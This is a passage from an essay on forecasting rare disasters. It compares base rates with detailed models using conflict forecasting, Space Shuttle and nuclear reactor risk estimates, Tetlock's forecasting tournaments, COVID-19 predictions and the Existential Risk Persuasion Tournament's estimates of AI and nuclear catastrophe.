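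The news-based model's results may differ because it uses a different kind of detail. Social and economic data change from year to year, while news changes daily and reflects what people at the scene have noticed. The difference could also come from the study designs, since one study compares countries by month and the other compares places within two countries by year.

Forecasts made before the events happen cannot be influenced by knowledge of the outcomes. ViEWS, an early-warning project run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has organised two competitions for such forecasts. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths from state-based conflict in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. Predicting change is harder than predicting where violence will be high, because teams cannot score well by repeating last month's figure. The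 organisers found that a combination of all the entries predicted better than the average entry. The entries used quite different data and methods, which suggests each contained some information the others lacked.

The second competition covered July 2024 to June 2025 and asked for a probability distribution over the number of deaths instead of a single figure. This suits rare disasters better, since a small chance of a very large war can matter more than the most likely outcome. One of the organisers' benchmarks used a country's monthly death counts from the previous twelve months as the range of possibilities for each month ahead. This is the most basic kind of outside view, with the country's own past year as the reference class. A complicated model is worth using only if it beats this benchmark. It has room to do so in countries that have been at peace for the past year, where the benchmark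 assigns zero probability to a new war.

### The Space Shuttle

Detailed evidence can produce badly wrong forecasts even for engineered systems, as it did for the Space Shuttle. Such evidence should be more useful for engineered systems than for countries, because people design the systems and can test their parts.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and NASA's management gave the lowest. Feynman remarked that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

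The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two were lost, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. The loss rate was therefore 1 in 68. With so few losses, the true average could, at 95% confidence, lie between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19, but 1 in 100,000 is far outside this range.

The first 24 shuttle flights landed safely, which favoured the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss per flight over the engineers' 1 in 100, but only by about 1.3 to 1. The loss of Challenger then favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. Over the whole programme, which had two losses, the evidence favoured the engineers' estimate by about 260,000 to 1. Few disputes about rare risks offer so many trials or such different estimates.

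Feynman's appendix also shows that the record of earlier rockets could have given a better estimate. A safety officer had counted the failures of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters, and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, since the count included early flights that revealed design errors. He wrote that special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled this risk.

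Kahneman recommends this procedure of starting from a base rate and adjusting it for the case. NASA officials rejected the base rate because it came from uncrewed rockets, and they argued that a crewed vehicle had to be much more reliable. That argument would have justified lowering the estimated failure rate somewhat. But to get from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000, the extra care would have had to prevent 1,999 of every 2,000 failures, and nobody had evidence of that.

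The engineers who gave figures near 1 in 100 knew the shuttle in detail, and their estimates roughly agreed with the broad evidence. The managers' figure, which proved wrong, was based on neither kind of evidence, so the case doesn't simply show that broad evidence is better than detail. Managers also had reasons to want a low estimate, since they had to defend the programme's budget and schedule. A similar pressure distorts cost forecasts for railways.

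NASA later recalculated the risk of past flights using the more complete model it had developed by the end of the programme, and got roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. If the risk was 1 in 10 for each of the first 25 flights, the chance of losing no shuttle in that period was only 7%. The risk changed little over those 25 flights, even as NASA gained experience, and then fell in steps, mostly after NASA had learned from the two accidents what needed fixing.

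The analysts already knew how both shuttles had been lost when they made these later estimates, so their figures can't show that a detailed model would have produced 1 in 10 in 1981. But the estimates do show that an average over the whole record can hide large changes in risk. If NASA's recalculation is right, the rate of 1 in 68 is about seven times too low for the early flights and somewhat too high for the last ones.

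### How a fault tree gives a number

Reactor engineers could not count meltdowns in the early 1970s, because commercial plants had hardly any. They could count the failures of pumps, valves and generators. A fault tree combines such figures into a probability for the whole system, using two kinds of connection. At an AND gate, every input has to fail, so independent probabilities multiply. At an OR gate, one failure is enough, and the probability for two independent inputs is

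P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B),

which is almost the same as the sum when both are small.

Take a reactor that needs electricity for cooling, with invented figures. It loses power from the grid about once in ten years. Two diesel generators stand by, and each has a 2% chance of failing when operators need it. The reactor loses all power only if the grid and both generators fail, which gives a yearly frequency of

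0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004,

or 1 in 25,000. If the cooling pumps also fail once in 50,000 years for other reasons, an OR gate adds 0.00002, and the reactor loses cooling about once in 17,000 years.

The multiplication is correct only if the generators fail independently. Suppose one failure in ten has a cause that disables both generators at once, such as bad fuel, a maintenance mistake or a flood. The chance that both fail is then 0.002 from shared causes plus 0.018 × 0.018 from separate ones, or about 0.0023. The frequency of losing all power rises to 1 in 4,300, almost six times the first answer.

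A third generator would reduce the frequency of total failure to about 1 in 1.25 million if the generators failed independently, but only to about 1 in 5,000 if the shared causes disable all three. So the more backups a design has, the more its calculated safety depends on the assumption of independence, and the less anyone learns from testing the parts separately.

Single events have disabled several reactor safety systems at once. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that relied on those cables, though the operators managed to keep the reactor cool. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power and a tsunami then flooded nearly all the emergency diesel generators. Three reactor cores melted. A fault tree that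 treated generator failures as independent would have made this outcome seem almost impossible.

Missing branches cause a separate problem. In the experiment with the car that wouldn't start, people failed to notice when a diagram left out common causes. An engineer can add a branch for floods only after thinking of floods and estimating how high the water could rise. That estimate requires a long record of tsunamis rather than records of diesel generators.

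### Reactor estimates and the count of accidents

The first full calculation of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the physicist Norman Rasmussen led for the American nuclear regulator. Its final report came out in 1975. The study used event trees to set out what could follow from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system would fail. It estimated the frequency of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

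In 1978 an independent panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study. The panel supported the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

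The world's commercial reactors have now operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the 1975 figure implies about one meltdown. The usual count includes Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and the three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. The result depends on whether Fukushima counts once or three times:

| What counts | Number | Observed frequency per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true figure is 1 in 20,000 |
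|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactor cores | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The second row is weaker evidence against the 1975 figure than it looks, because the calculation assumes that the five meltdowns were independent, when the three at Fukushima had a common cause. The same mistake undermines fault trees. Counting accidents is the fairer test of how often something goes badly wrong, though counting cores is more relevant to how much damage to expect. There are also older cases of partial melting, including one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France. Adding these three would bring the count of cores to eight.

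Defenders of the detailed estimates reply that such a count mixes very different reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design with no full containment building, and its power could rise as it lost cooling water. Rasmussen's team had studied two American plants. The United States has had one meltdown at a commercial power plant since the study, in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the true frequency is one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that period is 22%, so the American record is compatible with the study.

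The reply is correct, but narrowing the class also removes most of the evidence. One event in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with any frequency between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000 reactor-years. The American record therefore can't confirm the study's figure either.

Later studies gave more varied results. A 1990 assessment of five American plants put the frequency of core damage from faults inside the plant between about 4 in a million and several in 100,000 per year. Designers of the newest reactors claim less than 1 in a million. Establishing that claim from experience alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three million reactor-years without an accident, or 7,500 years with 400 reactors in operation. Anyone who accepts the figure therefore has to rely on the fault tree and assume it is very unlikely to be wrong.

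A fault tree can still be useful when its estimate of total risk is unreliable. The 1975 study found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, which had been regulators' main concern. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later was of the kind the study had emphasized. A stuck valve let cooling water escape, and operators who misread their instruments made the loss worse. Engineers need much less accuracy to compare two designs or find a weak point than to judge whether the total risk is acceptable.

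### Learning from near misses

Forecasters can use near misses to combine event counts with detailed analysis. The American nuclear regulator began a programme to do this after the Lewis panel recommended paying more attention to operating experience. For each serious incident, its analysts use a model of the plant to estimate the chance that the incident would have led to core damage. Adding up these chances gives an expected number of accidents, even if none occurred.

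For example, suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years there were ten incidents that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, and one that had a 1 in 20 chance. The expected number of accidents is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, or about 1 per 17,000 reactor-years. A count of zero accidents in the same period could rule out only frequencies above about 1 per 330 reactor-years. The extra precision comes from the plant model, though, and one incident accounts for most of the total. If analysts had put the chance of core damage in that incident at 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 20, the estimate would be 3.5 times higher.

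The first large analysis, published in 1982, covered American reactors from 1969 to 1979. It identified 169 incidents that could have led to an accident and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure. The nuclear industry's own institute objected that the estimate was much too high. At that rate, the United States would have had another 8 to 20 such accidents in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then, but it has had none.

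Either the estimate was too high or American reactors became much safer after Three Mile Island. Both are probably true, since regulators and operators changed training and equipment after the accident, partly in response to near misses. A warning that people act on is hard to check, because a successful response makes it look like a false alarm.

Some near misses had little effect because the people who needed to know about them did not learn of them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the valve in time. Much the same sequence occurred at Three Mile Island 18 months later, at nearly full power.

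Engineers also found warning signs in the shuttle's boosters. After several flights, the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster sections had heat damage, which on one flight reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to burn at all, so any damage meant that something was happening that the designers did not understand. He compared it to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the second is safe. A near miss can make a system seem either robust or dangerous, and telling which is right requires knowing how the damage occurs.

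In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley showed that damage on earlier shuttle flights could have been used to estimate the risk of Challenger's launch. They used data from the 23 earlier flights for which engineers had recovered and examined the boosters. Rings in the booster joints had been damaged more often in cold weather. Extrapolating to the 31°F (about −1°C) at Challenger's launch, they estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

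No shuttle had been lost at that point, and the base rate for solid rockets did not account for temperature. Only details of the joints could have shown that this launch was more dangerous than the others. But the statisticians made their estimate after the accident, when they already knew which part had failed and which variable to study. They also had to extrapolate, since the coldest earlier launch was at 53°F. Engineers at the company that made the boosters warned about the cold the night before the launch, without such an estimate, and their managers overruled them.

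Near-miss analysis is much weaker when applied to nuclear war, because the tournament forecasters who studied the Cold War's near misses had no equivalent of a plant model. The method works best when someone understands the system well enough to say what would have happened next.

### Horizon, number of events and stable causes

Detailed evidence seems to help most over short periods. The civil war models that use news or events forecast a month to a year ahead, while Goldstone's four-variable model was nearly as accurate four years ahead as two. This is partly because a temporary change in risk has less effect on the total risk over a longer period. If a country has a 0.2% chance of an outbreak each month, and news reports correctly show that the risk will be twice as high for the next six months, the chance of an outbreak in those six months rises from 1.2% to 2.4%. Over ten years, it only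 rises from 21.4% to 22.3%, because the news concerns one-twentieth of the period.

This argument does not apply to details that stay relevant for as long as the system exists. A design fault in a booster joint affects every flight until someone fixes it, so it can matter as much for a long forecast as for a short one. A forecaster looking decades ahead should therefore ask how long a fact will remain true, as well as whether it is broad or detailed.

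The number of past events determines how much detail a model can use. With 2,112 outbreaks of violence, a program can learn from thousands of words in the news. With 117 episodes, a model with four variables did as well as a neural network, and with 11 outbreaks, researchers could not agree which model had performed best. Because accidents are rare, engineers collect data on parts and near misses, which are far more common. They then need a theory of how the parts combine, and that theory may be wrong about causes shared by several failures.

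Changes in an event's causes weaken both kinds of evidence. Goldstone's model became less accurate as the sources of instability changed, and NASA's average of 1 in 68 combined flights before and after major repairs. A fault tree goes out of date when operators change their habits or a company replaces a part. Broad evidence has an advantage here because a wide class may include several earlier changes of the same kind. The 2,900 rocket flights included many new designs and their early mistakes, so they were a better guide to the first shuttle flights than to the later ones.

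Detailed estimates are probably too optimistic less often than the engineering cases suggest. People study the Shuttle and Three Mile Island because they had accidents, and few write about machines that had a low calculated risk and never failed. An unbiased test would use risk estimates collected for many systems before their outcomes were known. The civil war research comes closer to this because it includes every eligible country. In that research, the typical error of a structural warning was a false alarm.

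## Forecasting tournaments on politics and pandemics

Forecasting tournaments, unlike studies of famous accidents, score every question, whether or not anything dramatic happens. The longest record of such scores is in politics. But most of the questions are about fairly ordinary events, and the scores show who predicted well more clearly than they show why.

### Experts against simple rules

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who analyzed politics for a living to put probabilities on future events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts and more than 80,000 estimates, mostly for the next one to five years. The experts typically estimated the chances that something such as economic growth or political repression would increase, decrease or stay about the same. They answered questions both inside and outside their own fields. Tetlock compared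 their forecasts with simple rules based only on how often each outcome had occurred or on the recent trend.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) look back on the results. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The experts did beat chance, so Tetlock and his co-authors reject the popular summary that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". The Long Now Foundation, which hosted a talk by Tetlock, repeats that summary.

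Tetlock also asked the experts how they thought about politics, and placed them on a scale between hedgehogs and foxes, two types he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big theory, while foxes combine many partial explanations and readily admit exceptions. Foxes forecast more accurately. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own fields. Tetlock thought their knowledge of those fields mainly gave them more ways to defend their theory.

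This is good evidence against holding a theory rigidly, but it doesn't show that the theories were useless, because a hedgehog can score badly by being overconfident in a theory that is mostly right. Suppose a theory picks the right outcome 70% of the time. Someone who assigns its predictions a 95% probability gets an average Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who uses the same theory but assigns its predictions a 70% probability gets 0.21.

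The simple rules that the experts struggled to beat are also structural arguments. A hedgehog who is certain that arms races end in war makes the same mistake as one who is certain that deterrence always works.

### What the Good Judgment Project's training did

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a series of tournaments between five university teams. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute its lead over the simple average of the crowd to training the forecasters, having them work in teams and prediction markets, grouping the most accurate ones together as superforecasters, and adjusting the formulas that combined their answers.

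The training is the most useful of these methods for comparing kinds of evidence because the project assigned people to it at random. The lessons took less than an hour. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years. The paper's Brier scores add the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so answering 50% every time scores 0.5.

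| Year and course | Without training | With training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, expanded | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, expanded | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

In the first year the project tested two courses separately. The probability course taught people to use reference classes, historical trends, averages and statistical models. The scenario course taught them to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine the best and worst cases, which is closer to the inside view. The two courses helped about equally. So the experiment shows that a short course in careful forecasting helps, but not that base rates are more useful than thinking about the particular case.

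The evidence for using comparison classes comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. They ticked the box for comparison classes on 580 explanations, and the forecasts with those explanations had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for forecasts with no box ticked. Scores are in standard deviations from the average for each question, and lower is better. No other principle was significantly associated with better forecasts.

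This is only a correlation, because forecasters chose which principles to use. Explanations they labelled as reviews of past mistakes had by far the worst average, 1.04, probably because people write such reviews after a forecast goes wrong. Similarly, good forecasters may simply be more inclined to use comparison classes.

Principles about politics, such as knowing the main players and what they want, had no overall association with accuracy. But ticking a box for a principle taught in a short lesson doesn't show how much the person knew about politics. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, studied 743 of the project's participants and found that political knowledge predicted accuracy, as did cognitive ability, open-mindedness and frequent updating. The best forecasters were generalists by profession, but they knew a good deal about world affairs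 and kept up with the news.

Forecasters' written explanations also combine broad and detailed evidence. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to analyse these explanations. Top forecasters referred to comparison classes more often than others did, and they more often raised conflicting considerations and tried to reconcile them. For example, a forecaster might begin with how often presidents survive a disputed election, then consider what makes this president weaker than most and why the army might still support him.

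The project's questions limit how far these results apply to catastrophes. One asked whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 31 January 2012, and another whether a foreign force would fire on or enter Iran before September 2012. *Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023) reanalysed forecasts on 382 yes-or-no questions over roughly the last 100 days before their deadlines. Errors began to fall steadily only about two months before the deadline, so forecasters had difficulty even a few months ahead.

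The tournaments also included few extreme events. Superforecasters earned their title on questions like those about Kabila and Iran, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament they later underestimated progress in AI.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also collected a few much longer-range forecasts as a sideline to his first project. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Fifteen of the 47 were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions, and nine of them specialised in that subject. The other forecasters were highly educated generalists.

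Tetlock and his co-authors chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance. They also left out countries such as Iceland that would have been too easy to forecast. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear forecasts came true. India, which tested in 1998, counts once, while Pakistan and North Korea, which tested in 1998 and 2006, each count twice because they were on both lists. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases. The table shows ordinary Brier scores.

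| Question | Base rate | "No change" | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

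The nuclear specialists clearly beat both the base rate and the generalists on 10- and 25-year forecasts. On borders, specialists and generalists beat the base rate by the same amount. Knowing about particular countries therefore helped on both subjects, but professional expertise improved forecasts further only on nuclear weapons.

The base rate had an unfair advantage because the researchers set it to the frequency that later occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. But it was also very crude, giving Sweden the same chance as Pakistan. A slightly narrower rule would have done much better. The paper names five countries with weapons programmes under way: North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya. If someone in 1997 had given each of these a 40% chance over 25 years and every other country on the list zero, their Brier score would have been about 0.06, close to the specialists'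 0.05. Any figure between 20% and 60% would have scored below 0.07, still better than the generalists. Much of the specialists' advantage over the broad base rate could therefore have come from knowing whether each country had a weapons programme under way.

Tetlock and his co-authors also checked whether the specialists caught more cases just by predicting that many countries would go nuclear. They counted every forecast above 50% as a warning. Of the nuclear specialists' 66 warnings, 15 (23%) were false alarms, compared with 37 of the generalists' 83 (45%). The specialists gave warnings in 74% of the cases where a country did go nuclear, compared with 41% for the generalists, leaving out forecasts of exactly 50%. So the specialists missed fewer cases without raising more false alarms.

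Border specialists did no better than generalists in this respect. Of the specialists' 74 warnings, 24% were false alarms, compared with 27% for the generalists. The specialists warned about only 37% of the changes that took place, so missed changes were a bigger problem in the border forecasts than false alarms.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports average 25-year forecasts for individual countries. Specialists put Pakistan, North Korea and India between 71% and 75%, while generalists put each just over 50%. Specialists were less worried than generalists about Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. The specialists' main mistake was putting Iran at 52%.

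The political scientist Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists relied on a single broad theory, which holds that states in a dangerous world will eventually want their own bomb because they can't depend on allies. This theory predicts too many nuclear powers. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 25 or more. Specialists also considered domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of force. The country forecasts fit this explanation fairly well, but nobody recorded how the generalists had reasoned.

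These results come from small samples. According to an analysis in the same paper, acting whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the events, with false alarms on 4% of the non-events. But only one country on the lists, Pakistan, went nuclear within five years, so the 82% means that nine of eleven specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance. The three countries also account for every success at longer range. The study is good evidence that long-range expertise is possible, but only weak evidence of how common it is.

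### Experts and the public on COVID-19

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts (mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians) and 2,086 members of the public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Everyone made four predictions about the pandemic up to the end of the year. The table gives the median answers, with a separate column for laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

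| Prediction | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts were closer on all four questions, but their advantage varied a lot. Their median for the British death rate was off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 2.5 for numerate laypeople. Experts underestimated the number of deaths by a factor of 2.5 and numerate laypeople by a factor of 3. Recchia and colleagues suggest that experts may have known the early estimates of the death rate. To forecast the number of deaths, they also had to predict what the government and the public would do over the next eight months, and their training helped them much less with that.

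Participants also gave a range for each answer that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. A well-calibrated person would expect to be right on three of the four questions. The experts' ranges contained the outcome 1.8 times on average, compared with 0.7 for numerate laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople. Everyone was overconfident, then, but the experts were less so. (The outcomes for infections and death rates are themselves estimates, and people gave a single best guess before their range, which tends to make ranges too narrow.)

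Experts were overconfident even over short horizons. In mid-March 2020, 18 American specialists in infectious disease modelling forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by 22 March. Their combined 80% range was 7,061 to 24,180, and the actual number was 33,404. Experts can also err in the other direction, as many did when they predicted more deaths in the 2014 Ebola epidemic than occurred. A forecaster who learns that experts are overconfident should therefore widen the range on both sides, not just raise or lower the estimate.

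The British study didn't compare the experts with a base rate, so it can't show whether they would have beaten a simple extrapolation from earlier epidemics. It also compared them with members of the public instead of practised forecasters. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did better than infectious disease modellers on several questions about COVID-19. They did worse on others. In early May 2020, Metaculus users expected 197,000 American deaths by the end of the year and the modellers expected 256,000, while the official count was 379,705. The modellers' 80% range was also much wider, with an upper end of 1.2 million compared with 460,000 for Metaculus users.

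### When subject knowledge helped

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, in a response to the 25-year study, proposed that expertise helps most when an outcome has causes that are regular but not obvious. Generalists can predict an outcome as well as specialists if its causes are too regular, and nobody can predict it if they are too irregular. Building a bomb, for example, requires certain materials, technology and political decisions that specialists know how to recognise. But borders can change for many different reasons, and few people understand both Ethiopian and Ukrainian politics well.

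The results for COVID-19 also fit this explanation, since a disease's death rate is much more stable than how people respond to it. However, Treisman proposed the explanation after seeing the nuclear and border results. To test it properly, someone would need to classify subjects by how regular their causes are before the outcomes are known.

Where causes are regular, experts may not need a complicated model. Tetlock and his co-authors suggest that four questions might reproduce most of the nuclear forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or aid could persuade it to give up. This approach resembles the simple tallying rules that often predict better than regression. It also combines broad structural arguments with detailed domain evidence, because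 the questions apply to any country, but choosing them and answering them for North Korea takes detailed knowledge.

Specialist knowledge may also become less useful as the horizon lengthens. In the 25-year study, a method designed to combine different people's private information gave the best results at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average did slightly better at 25. The researchers infer that forecasters had distinct and useful information about the near future, while their disagreements about the distant future were mostly noise. The nuclear specialists' advantage still lasted for 25 years, probably because a weapons programme or a hostile neighbour can remain important for decades.

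These results don't settle whom to trust on the risk of nuclear war, which the 1997 group also estimated. The nuclear specialists put the chance of one within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No such war happened, so the specialists got better scores. But 25 years without nuclear war is only about 1.09 times as likely under the 11% forecast as under the 18% one. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average log score of −3.21 over the 10- and 25-year questions, compared with −2.63 for the others.

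Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock had told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Someone who thought an event had a 3% chance and someone who thought it had a 0.1% chance would both have answered zero, so even 25 years of outcomes can't show which of them judged small risks better. In the questions about nuclear weapons and borders, 65% of all answers were zero.

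## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Tetlock's forecasters in 1997 had to round a 3% chance of nuclear war down to zero, but this tournament asked for exact probabilities of disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Superforecasters and domain experts argued about their answers, and the institute offered them money for persuading one another. The tournament also included many short-range questions, so that researchers could later check whether people who forecast near events well were more or less worried about distant ones.

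### Participants and payment

A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the usual tournament format suits existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and early signs that track the distant outcome are hard to find. The organisers therefore rewarded reasoning as well as accuracy. The *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, from Phil Tetlock's research team, told applicants that they would also compete on how persuasive their explanations were.

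The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reverses these figures, but also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general, and only about 30 specialised in AI. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

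The tournament had four stages. In the first, participants forecast alone. In the second, they joined a team of either superforecasters or experts, and in the third, these teams merged into mixed ones. In the fourth, they read another team's reasoning before giving their final answers. There were 59 questions, many with several dates or parts, and the organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15.

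Participants could earn money for explanations that persuaded others and for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve soon. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers.

### How reciprocal scoring works

In 2022, the organisers could not yet reward participants for accurate forecasts about 2100. So besides giving their own probability for each long-range question, participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Those whose predictions were closest to these groups' answers got the best reciprocal scores, which the organisers could calculate at once.

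The method relies on forecasters expecting each other to look for the truth. A forecaster who expects a group of careful people to study the same evidence can best predict their answer by studying it too. But this doesn't hold when forecasters expect the other group to be wrong. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and knows that most superforecasters are sceptical, should predict a superforecaster median of perhaps 2%, so the score rewards them for knowing other people's opinions.

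In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

The superforecasters' better reciprocal scores would be a reason to favour their lower estimates if such scores were linked to accuracy on distant questions. Some evidence links them to accuracy on short-range questions, but none yet does so for long-range ones. The superforecasters also scored better because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts with one another for years, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts.

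The correlation could arise even if reciprocal scores had nothing to do with accuracy. Suppose people guess a median halfway between their own estimate and the true median of 3%. Someone whose own estimate is 30% guesses 16.5% and misses by 13.5 percentage points, while someone at 0.01% guesses 1.5% and misses by only 1.5 points. Very worried forecasters can be much further from a low median than very unworried ones, so measuring error in percentage points penalises them more. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most concerned about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk, but they may or may not also have misjudged the risk itself.

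### The forecasts for 2100

The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians, and Hadshar gives the medians for AI. In the table, the answers on AI and nuclear weapons are from experts in those fields.

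| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The gap on AI catastrophe was almost as large as the gap on catastrophe from any cause, so AI probably accounts for most of the disagreement about total risk, although the medians for separate causes don't necessarily add up to the median for the total. As a ratio, however, the gap on nuclear extinction was nearly as large as the gap on extinction from AI.

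Superforecasters estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons and a 2.13% chance of one caused by AI, but they thought AI was about five times more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones, in a separate survey after the tournament. They estimated a 0.05% chance of a catastrophe from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events.

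Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would kill nearly everyone. Superforecasters' medians imply 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons, while AI experts' medians imply 25% for AI. So the two groups disagree mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether that catastrophe would kill nearly everyone.

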